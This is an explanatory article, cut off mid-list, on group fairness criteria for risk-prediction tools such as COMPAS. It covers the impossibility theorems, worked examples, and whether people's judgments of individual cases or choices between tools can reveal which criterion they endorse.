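# Can judgments of individual outcomes reveal which group fairness criterion people endorse?

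## Group fairness criteria and four ways to ask about them

A group fairness criterion is a rule that some statistic of an algorithm's decisions must be equal across groups, for example between Black and white defendants or between women and men. Researchers in educational testing proposed such rules in the 1960s and 1970s, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note in their textbook chapter *Classification*. Computer scientists returned to the idea in the mid-2000s for software that predicts whether someone will reoffend, repay a loan or do well in a job, and there are now dozens of criteria. Several of the best known cannot all be met at once under ordinary conditions, so whoever builds or buys such software has to choose among them. One proposal is to choose the criterion that ordinary people favour, which requires finding out which one they favour.

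Much of the current interest goes back to a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its maker, Northpointe, derives a score from 1 to 10 from answers to 137 questions, none of which is about race. In May 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation that alleged the tool was biased against Black people. The reporters had obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. They counted every score above 4 as "higher risk", as ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black defendants higher risk, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 48 percent of white defendants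 low risk, compared with 28 percent of Black defendants.

Northpointe answered that the tool was equally accurate for both groups. A "higher risk" label meant much the same for each, it argued, because 63 percent of the Black defendants and 59 percent of the white defendants with that label went on to reoffend. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also defended COMPAS, arguing that people with the same score reoffended at similar rates in both groups. Northpointe, now called equivant, complained in its *Response to ProPublica* of misspecified regression models and wrongly defined terms, among other things. On the central point, though, both sides were using the same counts. ProPublica explained in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that the company was describing the test's predictive values, while the reporters had compared true and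 false positive rates. The statistician Andrew Gelman, whom ProPublica consulted, thought such a system might be unbiased from the sentencing judge's point of view but biased from the defendant's.

### The criteria

All the figures in the dispute come from one table that compares the tool's predictions with what happened. These are ProPublica's counts for the 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

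| | Rated low risk | Rated higher risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did not reoffend | True negatives (TN): 990 Black, 1,139 white | False positives (FP): 805 Black, 349 white |
| Reoffended | False negatives (FN): 532 Black, 461 white | True positives (TP): 1,369 Black, 505 white |

Throughout, "positive" means that the tool predicts the person will reoffend. A group's base rate is the share of its members who actually have the outcome being predicted. Here, 51 percent of the Black defendants and 39 percent of the white defendants reoffended. Each criterion below is met when a particular fraction calculated from the table is the same for both groups.

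| Criterion | Fraction to equalise | Black | White |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demographic parity | (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + TN + FN) | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate parity | FP / (FP + TN) | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate parity | FN / (FN + TP) | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive parity | TP / (TP + FP) | 63% | 59% |
| Accuracy parity | (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN) | 64% | 67% |

Demographic parity means that equal shares of each group receive the positive prediction, regardless of whether they go on to reoffend. False positive rate parity means that the tool wrongly flags equal shares of the people in each group who will not reoffend, and false negative rate parity means that it misses equal shares of those who will. Having both is usually called equalised odds. Predictive parity means that equal shares of the people flagged in each group reoffend, which is the same as equal false discovery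 rates, FP / (TP + FP). Accuracy parity, which some papers call error parity, means that predictions are correct equally often in each group.

Calibration needs the full score, not just the two categories. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines a score as calibrated when P(reoffends | score = s, group = Black) = P(reoffends | score = s, group = white) for every score s. This means that people with the same score reoffend equally often whichever group they belong to. A stricter version, common where scores are meant as probabilities, also requires the shared rate to equal the score, so that 30 percent of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend. A calibrated score can still fail the similar criterion of predictive parity once someone cuts it into "low" and "high", because the people above the cut may be spread differently over the scores in each group.

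ProPublica judged COMPAS by parity in false positive and false negative rates, Northpointe by predictive parity, and Flores and colleagues by calibration. Chouldechova proved that when base rates differ between groups, a tool like COMPAS cannot both satisfy predictive parity and equalise the two error rates. Nobody in the dispute argued for demographic parity, which Chouldechova called difficult to motivate for predictions of reoffending. However, demographic parity came out ahead in one of the first experiments with lay people.

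The predictive values are less reliable than the false positive and false negative rates. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters had misapplied a cut-off date, which raised the overall reoffending rate in their two-year data from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The predictive values of 63 and 59 percent are therefore probably too high, but the mistake barely affects the false positive and false negative rates.

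The literature uses "accurate" for different quantities, which matters to anyone writing a questionnaire. Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning*, summarise Northpointe's defence as equal accuracy, while Chouldechova describes it as predictive parity. ProPublica used "predictive accuracy" for a third quantity, the chance that the tool ranks a random pair of defendants in the right order, which was 62.5 percent for white defendants and 62.3 percent for Black defendants.

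People also confuse the false positive rate with the false discovery rate. The false positive rate is the share of people who did not reoffend who were flagged, while the false discovery rate is the share of flagged people who did not reoffend. *Machine Bias* printed its false positive rates beside the label "Labeled Higher Risk, But Didn't Re-Offend", which fits either reading, and in a later article ProPublica described the 45 percent as a share of the higher-risk Black defendants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* also defines the false positive rate with the wrong denominator. The true share of flagged people who did not reoffend was 37 percent for Black defendants and 41 percent for white ones, so a reader who mistakes one rate for the other gets the direction of the disparity backwards. If professional writers make this mistake, survey respondents presumably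 do too.

### What counts as a positive

When "positive" means "predicted to reoffend", a false positive harms the defendant, who may lose bail or get a longer sentence over a crime that never happens. (Chouldechova points out that a high-risk label can be a benefit when agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help.) In studies of lending and hiring, a positive prediction usually benefits the applicant. For instance, in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2019) describes an imaginary employer who invites applicants to interview if a model makes a sufficiently positive prediction about them. In that setting, a false negative harms the applicant, a good candidate whom the model turns down.

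A paper's subject area doesn't reliably show which convention it uses. Sargent and Weber (2021), in *Identifying biases in legal data*, study bail decisions, but they predict release without payment, so "positive" is a benefit even in a criminal court. Harrison and colleagues didn't use the term with their participants and instead described defendants as "mistakenly denied bail".

Swapping which outcome is labeled positive leaves demographic parity and accuracy parity unchanged. It exchanges the false positive and false negative rates, and it makes predictive parity a condition on the people the tool clears instead of those it flags. Among defendants COMPAS rated low risk, 65 percent of Black defendants and 71 percent of white defendants had no new arrests, a somewhat wider gap than the one Northpointe cited for high-risk defendants. Two studies that both report support for "equal false positive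 rates" may therefore have measured different things, one sympathy for people wrongly flagged and the other sympathy for people wrongly cleared.

### Individual fairness

Group criteria have a rival that makes no mention of groups. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed that a fair classifier treats similar individuals similarly, where a measure specific to the task determines how similar two people are. A related version rules out favouring a less qualified person over a more qualified one. In Binns's example, the employer adjusts the model so that it stops favouring men, and a man then complains that women with very similar qualifications got interviews when he did not. His complaint is about a pair of people. It would stand or fall the same way if nobody had ever computed a rate for men or for women. (Binns himself thinks that the two kinds of fairness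 conflict only in application and rest on the same moral concerns.)

Individual fairness is hard to apply in practice because it requires a measure of how similar two people are. One proposal in the literature is to have a panel of ethical experts compare pairs of candidates and to learn the measure from their judgments. Judgments about pairs suit this task because similarity is a relation between two people. A group criterion, by contrast, is a property of the whole table, so no single decision can satisfy or violate it.

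The maxim that like cases should be treated alike also doesn't settle which group criterion to prefer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it can support either side of the COMPAS dispute, depending on whether "alike" means alike in what people will do or in the score they received.

### Four levels of questioning

Researchers have asked people about group fairness criteria at four levels, which differ in how much of the table respondents see and who does the arithmetic.

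A case judgment is a verdict on the treatment of one person, or of one person compared with another. For example, a question might be: "These two defendants were arrested for similar thefts. The tool rated one high risk and the other low risk. Was that fair?" *Machine Bias* opens with such a pair. Brisha Borden, who is Black and was 18, had tried to ride off on a child's bicycle and scooter worth $80 in all. She had a juvenile record of misdemeanours, and COMPAS gave her a risk score of 8. Vernon Prater, who is white and was 41, had shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools. He had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, and he got a 3. Two years later she had no new charges, and he was serving eight years for another theft. Hardly anyone will call those scores fair, but a reader's "unfair" could be a response to any of four facts: she is a false positive, he is a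 false negative, the person with the worse record got the lower risk score, and the two differ in race.

For a set judgment, people see a list of individual decisions with group membership visible. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) showed each participant up to 20 displays. Each display showed ten hypothetical people, with colours marking race and gender, what happened to each person, and what two algorithms had predicted. For each display, participants answered the question "Which of the two algorithms is more discriminatory?" A participant can work out every rate in the criteria table from such a display, but has to count the cases or go by an impression.

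In rate judgments, people are given each group's rates, so they don't have to work them out from individual outcomes. Harrison and colleagues showed each of 502 online workers statistics on how two bail models treated white and African-American defendants, then asked which model was fairer. In one pairing, the first model was right 61 percent of the time for both groups but mistakenly denied bal to 45 percent of one group and 24 percent of the other. The second mistakenly denied bail to 35 percent of each group but was right 79 percent of the time for one and 53 percent for the other. Participants could weigh only the two properties that the researchers had chosen to show them.

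In direct elicitation, researchers explain the criteria and ask people to choose or rank them. They might ask, "Which of these should a bail tool keep equal between Black and white defendants: the share of harmless people it wrongly flags, or the share of flagged people who really do reoffend?" A single study can also mix levels. In one version of their experiment, Srivastava and colleagues had participants justify each choice between algorithms by selecting from a menu of precomputed statistics, which brings a set judgment close to a choice of criterion.

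### Conforming and endorsing

A set of answers conforms to a criterion when it matches the answers the criterion requires. A person endorses a criterion when they understand it and accept it as the standard the algorithm ought to meet. A person can give conforming answers without endorsing the criterion, or endorse it without giving conforming answers.

COMPAS came close to conforming to predictive parity, but its makers may not have endorsed that criterion. Harrison and colleagues remark that the makers may not have known about the unequal false positive rates before ProPublica published them, in which case they never consciously preferred predictive parity to equal false positive rates. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give a reason to expect conformity without endorsement in general, because ordinary training tends to produce scores that are roughly calibrated for each group even without a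 fairness goal.

People can conform by accident in the same way. Someone who looks at ten defendants and always objects to the algorithm that flags more of the Black defendants will often give the answers that satisfy demographic parity, but may have no view on whether algorithms should flag equal shares of each race. People can just as easily endorse a criterion without conforming to it. A participant who wants equal false positive rates has to find the defendants who did not reoffend, split them by race and compare two fractions, up to 20 times, and may get it wrong.

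Researchers often move without comment from saying that people's judgments conform to a criterion to saying that people endorse it. Srivastava and colleagues registered hypotheses about which criterion participants' responses would be "compatible with", which concerns conforming. In their abstract, they report which criterion "most closely matches people's idea of fairness", which sounds like endorsement. The step may be justified, but it needs an argument, because a designer who adopts a criterion on the public's authority is relying on the public's endorsement of it. The question is whether a person's answers about individual cases and small sets of decisions, however many a researcher collects, determine which criterion that person would choose if someone explained the criteria and asked.

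## Theorems showing that the criteria conflict

A group's base rate, its two error rates and the share of its flagged members who reoffend are all calculated from the same four counts, so any three of these rates fix the fourth. Chouldechova's proof that the criteria conflict relies on this relationship. At about the same time, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a parallel result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. These results determine which questions can make a respondent choose between criteria.

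### Chouldechova's identity

Suppose a group has N people and base rate p. FPR and FNR are its false positive and false negative rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of positive predictions that are correct. Predictive parity requires PPV to be equal across groups.

1. In this group, pN people will reoffend, and the tool catches all but a fraction FNR of them. So TP = pN × (1 − FNR).
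2. Among the people the tool flags, there are (1 − PPV) wrong flags for every PPV right ones. So FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. The other (1 − p)N people will not reoffend. So FPR = FP / ((1 − p)N).

Putting the first two lines into the third cancels N and leaves

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The first factor is the group's odds of reoffending. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, the other two factors are identical, so the groups' false positive rates are proportional to their odds. Different base rates then mean different false positive rates.

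With the COMPAS counts, the three factors multiply to 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72 = 0.45 for Black defendants and 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52 = 0.23 for white defendants. The odds of reoffending differ most. The tool also flagged a larger share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among white defendants, which widened the gap, and its slightly higher PPV for Black defendants narrowed it a little.

For predictive parity, the exception is slightly wider than perfect prediction, the condition usually given. If PPV is 100 percent, the middle factor is zero and so is the false positive rate, whatever the base rate. A tool that flagged a fifth of the future reoffenders in each group and nobody else would therefore have equal PPVs, equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. So would a tool that flagged the same share of harmless people in each group and nobody else. No risk tool in use comes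 close to avoiding all false positives, so in practice the criteria still conflict.

### Two groups of 100 defendants

Suppose that groups A and B each have 100 defendants, of whom 60 in A and 30 in B would reoffend. A tool has a PPV of 75 percent and a false negative rate of 20 percent in both groups. In A, it correctly flags 48 of the 60 who would reoffend. Those 48 are 75 percent of everyone it flags, so it flags 64 people, 16 of them wrongly. In B, it correctly flags 24 of the 30 and flags 32 people in total, 8 of them wrongly. The false positive rate is therefore 40 percent in A, where 16 of the 40 people who would not reoffend are flagged, and 11.4 percent in B, where 8 of 70 are.

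A court that wants equal false positive rates has to give something up. It could keep the false negative rates at 20 percent and let B's false positive rate rise to 40 percent, but the tool would then wrongly flag 28 people in B instead of 8, and only 46 percent of its flags in B would be correct. Better prediction for A would not preserve predictive parity either. If the tool lowered A's false positive rate to 11.4 percent while still flagging 48 reoffenders, its PPV in A would rise to 91 percent.

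The other option is to hold PPV at 75 percent in both groups and let the false negative rates differ. The court could do this by ignoring some flags at random, which leaves PPV unchanged. If the court kept 16 of the 64 flags in A and 28 of the 32 in B, both false positive rates would be 10 percent, but the tool would miss 80 percent of the reoffenders in A and 30 percent of those in B.

| Tool (figures for A / B) | People flagged | PPV | False positive rate | False negative rate |
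| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 64 / 32 | 75% / 75% | 40% / 11.4% | 20% / 20% |
| Equal error rates | 64 / 52 | 75% / 46% | 40% / 40% | 20% / 20% |
| Equal false positive rates and PPV | 16 / 28 | 75% / 75% | 10% / 10% | 80% / 30% |
| Equal flagging and PPV | 32 / 32 | 75% / 75% | 20% / 11.4% | 60% / 20% |

The last row shows that some pairs of criteria are compatible. If the court ignores half of the flags in A, it gets both demographic parity and predictive parity, although both error rates now differ between the groups. Accuracy parity can also coexist with equal error rates. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, write accuracy as p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)(1 − FPR). If FNR and FPR are equal, p drops out. A tool with an FNR and FPR of 20 percent is right 80 percent of the time in both groups, with PPVs of 86 percent in A and 63 percent in B.

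### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg and colleagues worked with scores that courts or doctors read as probabilities. Their model sorts people into bins on the basis of what is known about them, and gives everyone in a bin the same score. They asked when such a scheme can meet three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups.** Among the members of each group who get a score v, a fraction v has the outcome.
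- **Balance for the negative class.** People without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the positive class.** People with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

The balance conditions correspond to equal false positive and false negative rates. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that all three conditions can hold at once only if the available information allows perfect prediction or the groups have equal base rates.

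The proof adds up a group's scores in two ways. By calibration, the scores in each bin sum to the number of people in it who have the outcome, so the average score across the whole group equals its base rate p. Now let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. The group's average is also (1 − p)x + py. Setting the two equal gives

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

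The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. In the example, they would have to satisfy both x = 1.5(1 − y) for group A and x = 0.43(1 − y) for group B. These lines cross only where y = 1 and x = 0, so everyone who will reoffend scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. If the base rates are equal, the lines are identical, and all three conditions can be met without perfect prediction. The simplest way is to give everyone the base rate as their score, but this doesn't help a judge predict who will reoffend.

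The argument does not depend on how the scores are produced. A panel of judges estimating risk by hand would face the same conflict, so dropping the software does not avoid it.

Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a scheme that nearly meets all three conditions must have nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. Bell and colleagues thought that the criteria could often still be reconciled in practice, since practitioners may accept a gap of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points. They found large sets of possible models with only small gaps in false positive rates, false negative rates and PPV, even when base rates differed moderately. If base rates are 50 and 40 percent and both error rates are 20 percent in each group, the PPVs work out to 80 and 73 percent, so someone who tolerates a gap of ten points does not have to give up any of the three criteria. With the base rates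 of 60 and 30 percent in the example, the same error rates leave a PPV gap of 23 points.

### How far the conflict reaches

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) extends these results by treating demographic parity, equalised odds and sufficiency (the looser form of calibration) together as conditions on scores. It shows that when base rates differ, an imperfect score with any predictive value can satisfy at most one of the three. Sufficiency is stricter than predictive parity because it also requires people labelled low-risk to reoffend at the same rate in both groups. The tool with equal flagging and equal PPVs does not meet this requirement, because 53 percent of the people it clears in A reoffend, compared with 9 percent in B.

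Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, examine demographic parity and equalised odds, which can both hold only if base rates are equal or the classifier is random. In their hypothetical bank, 33 percent of experienced workers and 10 percent of young workers would repay a mortgage on time. The bank preselects 30 percent of the applicants in each group, including 30 percent of those who would repay and 30 percent of those who would not. It meets both criteria, but its selection is no better than random at identifying who would repay. Bargh and colleagues recommend checking base rates before relying on demographic parity, which many legal frameworks use because it doesn't require knowing the true outcomes.

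Most of the early proofs for yes-or-no predictions covered only two possible outcomes. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) proves that equalised odds and sufficiency exclude each other for any number of outcomes and groups. The proof assumes that base rates differ between groups and that people with each true outcome sometimes receive at least one prediction in common, including people in a group whose base rates differ from the overall rates. A perfect predictor never meets the second condition.

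The conflict can disappear when outcomes are measured on a continuous scale. In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) constructed an artificial case where outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the score is 0.25 for everyone in the lower half and 0.75 for everyone in the upper half. One group makes up 10 percent of the lower half and 90 percent of the upper half, so its average outcome is much higher than the other group's. The predictions are far from perfect, yet the score is calibrated in each group and people with the same outcome get the same score. Elzayn and Goldin also proved that the conflict returns if a group's share of the people with a given outcome rises or falls steadily with the outcome and the predictions don't exaggerate differences between people.

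Two further results concern limits other than conflicts between familiar criteria. Smola and Smola prove, in the theorem their paper is named after, that no finite list of criteria can certify a model as fair. Each criterion compares the groups' averages of some function of people's data. If the data differ at all between the groups, there is another function whose averages differ, even when base rates are equal. The proof doesn't show that this difference would matter to anyone, so it is weak evidence that a person with a short list of demands is making a mistake.

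Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, showed that enforcing even a single criterion can reduce overall accuracy if one group is harder to predict. The original tool in the example is wrong about 28 percent of the people in A and 14 percent of those in B, or 21 percent overall. If no tool can have an error rate below 28 percent for A, accuracy parity raises the overall error rate to at least 28 percent. Than also proved that learning from a limited sample can produce disparities even when a perfectly fair and accurate rule exists, partly because small groups are harder to learn about.

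### Behaviour that responds to the classifier

All these theorems take base rates as given. If people change their behavior because of how a system will classify them, whoever runs the system has some influence over the base rates. *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning* (Somerstep, Ritov and Sun, 2024) uses this to argue that a policymaker could steer two groups towards equal base rates in the long run, after which the criteria would no longer conflict. Its main example is an employer whose hiring policy gives workers a reason to acquire skills.

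*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) shows what it can take to achieve equal error rates and predictive parity together. In its model, each person decides whether to comply with a rule, such as a tax law, and complying has a personal cost. A classifier then gives a favourable decision to a fraction TPR of those who complied and a fraction FPR of those who didn't. If the favourable decision is worth r, a person complies when the cost is no more than r × (TPR − FPR). The designer first equalises the error rates by randomising some decisions, then adjusts r separately for each group until both groups comply at the same rate. The compliance rates are the base rates, so both base rates and error rates are now equal, and predictive parity follows.

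But the same decision may now have different consequences for different groups. In one of Penn and Patty's examples, half of group X would comply without any incentive, compared with 16 percent of group Y, whose costs are higher throughout. To bring Y up to 50 percent, the designer attaches a reward to the favourable decision for members of Y and nothing for members of X. Whenever one group's costs are higher throughout, equal consequences are incompatible with having both equal error rates and predictive parity. In other cases a common reward can work. In a second example, a large enough reward raises compliance to 84 percent in both groups. In a third, the only common incentive that equalises the groups punishes compliance, which falls to 16 percent in both.

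People must still choose, but instead of choosing only among unequal rates, they face options that can include unequal penalties or rewards, to which they may object just as strongly. The method also depends on people anticipating the classifier. Penn and Patty exclude past criminal history and medical diagnoses because no incentive can change them. The method cannot resolve the conflict in a survey that tells participants what each hypothetical defendant went on to do, because those base rates are fixed. A participant might still reasonably reply that the authorities should try to reduce the difference in base rates instead, but a questionnaire that offers only a choice of tools cannot record that answer.

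### Questions that force a choice

Suppose that 50 of the 100 defendants in each group would reoffend, and that a tool flags 50 in each, 40 of them rightly. It flags the same share of each group, its error rates are 20 percent in both, and its PPV and accuracy are 80 percent in both. Supporters of every criterion can approve of this tool, so their approval doesn't reveal which criterion they endorse. A researcher could invent two worse tools that break different criteria and ask which is fairer, but no one would have to accept either. When base rates are equal, a tool can satisfy one criterion without violating the others, although doing so may reduce accuracy.

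Perfect prediction has much the same effect. If the tool flags exactly the 60 people in A and the 30 in B who would reoffend, it satisfies every criterion in the debate except demographic parity. A question about such a tool can therefore distinguish demographic parity from the other criteria, but not false positive rate parity from predictive parity. Distinguishing those two requires unequal base rates and a tool that produces some false positives.

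Asking about the criteria one at a time fails for a different reason, which is that someone can approve of every criterion without saying which one to give up. A person may agree that a tool should wrongly flag equal shares of the harmless people in each group, and also agree that a flag should be equally reliable for both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues regard each of their conditions as a natural notion of fairness, so most people may well approve of all of them.

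The answer may also be a matter of degree. Elzayn and Goldin argue that the concerns behind the criteria grow with the size of the gap, and they derived an equation for how the gaps are linked. For predictions of a yes-or-no outcome that are calibrated over the whole population, a weighted sum of the gaps between groups equals

(mean squared error) × (A's share of people with the outcome − A's share of people without it).

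They call this product the "total unfairness budget". In the 100-defendant example, A has 60 of the 90 reoffenders and 40 of the 110 others, so the second factor is 0.30. The original tool has a budget of 0.050. About 42 percent of it comes from the unequal false positive rates, and the rest comes from the low-risk label, which is wrong for 12 of the 36 people cleared in A but only 6 of the 68 cleared in B. Switching to equal error rates removes the first gap but makes the predictions worse and raises the budget to 0.063. When Elzayn and Goldin applied standard fairness methods to the COMPAS data, methods that shrank one gap also tended to enlarge another and increase the total.

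The weights in this equation reflect how many people of each group are in each category, not moral importance, and gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Elzayn and Goldin say that their identity doesn't determine which allocation of unfairness is right. A person could weight the gaps quite differently. Someone who counted every percentage point of difference in PPV, false positive rate and false negative rate equally would be almost indifferent between the original tool, with a gap of 28.6 points, and the tool with equal error rates, with a gap of 28.8. They would rank the tool with equal false positive rates and equal PPVs well below both, because its false negative rates are 50 points apart.

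Someone firmly committed to one criterion may still not have decided how large the gaps on the others should be. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) gives a method for finding, among the classifiers that satisfy predictive parity, the one whose error rates differ least between groups. A participant who insists on equal false positive rates also leaves a choice open, because two tools in the table meet that requirement. One wrongly flags 40 percent of harmless people in both groups, and the other wrongly flags only 10 percent but misses 80 percent of the reoffenders in A. A researcher who recorded only that this participant favours false positive rate parity could not tell a court which of the two to use.

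## What judgments can reveal in principle

If supporters of predictive parity and supporters of false positive rate parity would give the same answer to every question in a survey, researchers could not use it to tell the two groups apart, even if a million people took it and none made a mistake. Statisticians call this a failure of identification. A set of questions identifies a person's criterion if enough answers to them could single it out among the candidates. Whether the answers could do so depends partly on the response model, which is the researcher's assumption about how a person who holds a given criterion answers a given question.

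### Verdicts on individual decisions

A judgment of one decision can depend on the person's features (such as age and criminal record), their group, the tool's prediction and what the person later did. A group fairness criterion depends on the predictions and outcomes of everyone in the population, so the same person can appear in one population where the criterion holds and another where it fails.

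In the example with 100 defendants in each group, the original tool flags 64 people in A and 32 in B. The table shows how the gaps between the groups would change, in percentage points, if the court cleared one of those 32, a man who would not have reoffended, and compares this with clearing someone else.

| Change to the original tool | Flagging rate gap | False positive rate gap | False negative rate gap | PPV gap | Accuracy gap |
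| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32 | 28.6 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Clear a wrongly flagged member of B | 33 | 30.0 | 0 | 2.4 | 15 |
| Clear a wrongly flagged member of A | 31 | 26.1 | 0 | 1.2 | 13 |
| Clear a rightly flagged member of B | 33 | 28.6 | 3.3 | 0.8 | 13 |

Removing the flag from the man in B leaves 31 people flagged in B and 64 in the other group, with false positive rates of 10 percent and 40 percent. The PPVs, which were equal, become 77.4 percent in B and 75 percent in the other group. Four of the five gaps between the groups grow and none shrinks. Yet a supporter of any of these criteria may well say that flagging him was unfair, because he was never going to commit a crime. That judgment is about the error in his case, not parity between the groups.

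For demographic parity and the two error rates, changing one decision moves a group's rate by a fixed amount. One wrong flag raises B's false positive rate by 1/70, or 1.4 points, and A's by 1/40, or 2.5 points. Smola and Smola classify these criteria as linear because they compare averages. Predictive parity compares ratios, so the effect of one decision depends on how many other people the tool flags. Clearing the man raises B's PPV by 2.4 points under the original tool, but by only 0.9 points under the tool with equal error rates, which flags 52 people in B.

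Even for the linear criteria, whether the change narrows or widens the gap depends on which group has the higher rate. Another tool in the example flags 16 people in A and 28 in B. If it had flagged the same man, clearing him would narrow the flagging gap from 12 points to 11, although nothing about him or his treatment would be different.

Case judgments would reveal a criterion if people judged each decision by its effect on the gap between the groups. A supporter of false positive rate parity would then defend the wrong flag in B and condemn an identical one in A. A supporter of demographic parity would also object to clearing a rightly flagged member of B, which doesn't affect false positive rates. But people are unlikely to answer this way, and they would need to know the whole table to do so. More plausibly, they call mistakes unfair. The original tool makes 42 mistakes, and supporters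 of all five criteria could call exactly those 42 decisions unfair and the other 158 fair. If they judged this way, asking about thousands more defendants still wouldn't reveal which criterion each person supports.

Judgments that compare two people don't reveal which group fairness criterion someone endorses. A person who objects because the tool flags only one of two similar defendants is appealing to individual fairness, which a tool can satisfy with almost any group rates.

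### One cut-off for everybody

Some people may judge each decision by a rule that doesn't mention groups, such as "flag anyone who is more likely than not to reoffend". The original tool could be following this rule. Suppose that, given the information available to the court, everyone the tool flagged had a 75 percent risk of reoffending, while the people it cleared had a risk of 33 percent in A and 9 percent in B. Someone who judges by this rule would approve of all 200 decisions.

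Those verdicts result in false positive rates of 40 and 11.4 percent, but they don't show whether the respondent accepts those rates. Two people could give the same 200 answers and then disagree once they saw the rates. One might accept them as a consequence of treating equal risks equally, while the other might be appalled and want a different cut-off for each group.

The disparities from a single cut-off can be large in practice. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 to study a lender that approves anyone whose score implies at least an 82 percent chance of not defaulting. Among applicants who would not have defaulted, Black applicants were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian applicants. Giving these reliable borrowers the same chance of a loan regardless of race required different cut-offs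 by race, and reduced the lender's profit from 99.3 to 92.8 percent of the maximum. Demographic parity reduced profit to 69.8 percent and reversed the disadvantage for reliable Black borrowers. Someone who approved the lender's decisions one by one would have expressed no opinion on these alternatives.

### Choosing between tools described by their rates

Questions about whole tools can reveal more than judgments of individual outcomes, and research on metric elicitation shows how much more under stated assumptions. In metric elicitation, a respondent repeatedly chooses between two classifiers, and an algorithm uses the choices to calculate how much each kind of error matters to that respondent. Hiranandani (2021) explains in *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications* that the method asks for comparisons because people are often inaccurate when they give absolute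 ratings.

The simplest version involves no groups. Suppose a person values a cancer test at w × TN + (1 − w) × TP, where TN and TP are the shares of patients whom it correctly clears and correctly flags. The best test for this person flags everyone whose risk of cancer is at least w. Someone with w = 0.125 values a true positive seven times as much as a true negative, and wants the test to flag anyone with a risk of 12.5 percent or more. Since the weight equals the person's favourite cut-off, the algorithm searches for that cut-off. It divides the range of cut-offs into quarters, asks the person to compare tests at neighbouring points, keeps the half of the range that must contain the favourite, and repeats.

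Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, ran the first test of this method with human respondents, using ten people. They needed about 20 comparisons to estimate each person's weight, then asked for 15 more choices between randomly selected pairs of tests. For nine of the ten people, the estimated weight predicted more than 85 percent of those choices. None of the ten could say with full confidence how many times worse a missed cancer was than a false alarm, so comparing tests seems to have revealed a weight they could not state directly. But the study had no baseline. All ten people put more weight on catching cancers, and a simpler rule, such as always preferring the test that misses fewer, might have predicted their choices about as well. The study also had no protected groups, so it did not test whether the method can recover a fairness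 criterion.

The version for fairness comes from Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*. It assumes that the respondent prefers whichever tool has the lower cost. With two groups and a yes-or-no prediction, the cost is

(1 − λ) × (a₁ × FPR + a₂ × FNR) + λ × (b₁ × |FPR gap| + b₂ × |FNR gap|).

FPR and FNR are the rates for both groups together. The a's measure how bad each kind of error is, and the b's measure how bad it is for the groups to differ in each error rate. No weight is negative, and the squares of each pair add up to 1. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of the gaps relative to the errors. A pure supporter of false positive rate parity has b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0, and someone who cares equally about both gaps has b₁ = b₂ ≈ 0.71. If the algorithm recovers all these numbers, it reveals the person's criterion and how many extra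 errors they would accept to satisfy it.

A single choice does not reveal either. Suppose that two respondents consider false positives and false negatives equally bad and both have λ = 0.5, but one cares only about the gap in false positive rates and the other only about the gap in false negative rates. They must choose between the original tool and the one with equal error rates, which wrongly flags 20 more people in B. For the first respondent, the original has a cost of 0.29 and the alternative 0.21, so they choose the alternative. For the second, the costs are 0.15 and 0.21, so they choose the original. But the first respondent would also choose the original if their λ were below 0.31, because the extra errors would then outweigh the gap. A researcher who saw only a choice of the original could not tell whether the respondent supports false negative rate parity or has a weaker commitment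 to false positive rate parity.

The algorithm separates these possibilities in three stages:

1. **The errors.** It offers pairs of tools that have the same error rates in both groups. Both gaps are zero, so the choices depend only on a₁ and a₂.
2. **The gaps.** It fixes one group's treatment at an extreme, for example by flagging everyone in B, and varies the error rates in A. Wrongly flagging more people in A now adds errors but narrows the gap in false positive rates. The amount of extra error that the respondent tolerates reveals the b's, after a second run in which the tool flags nobody in B.
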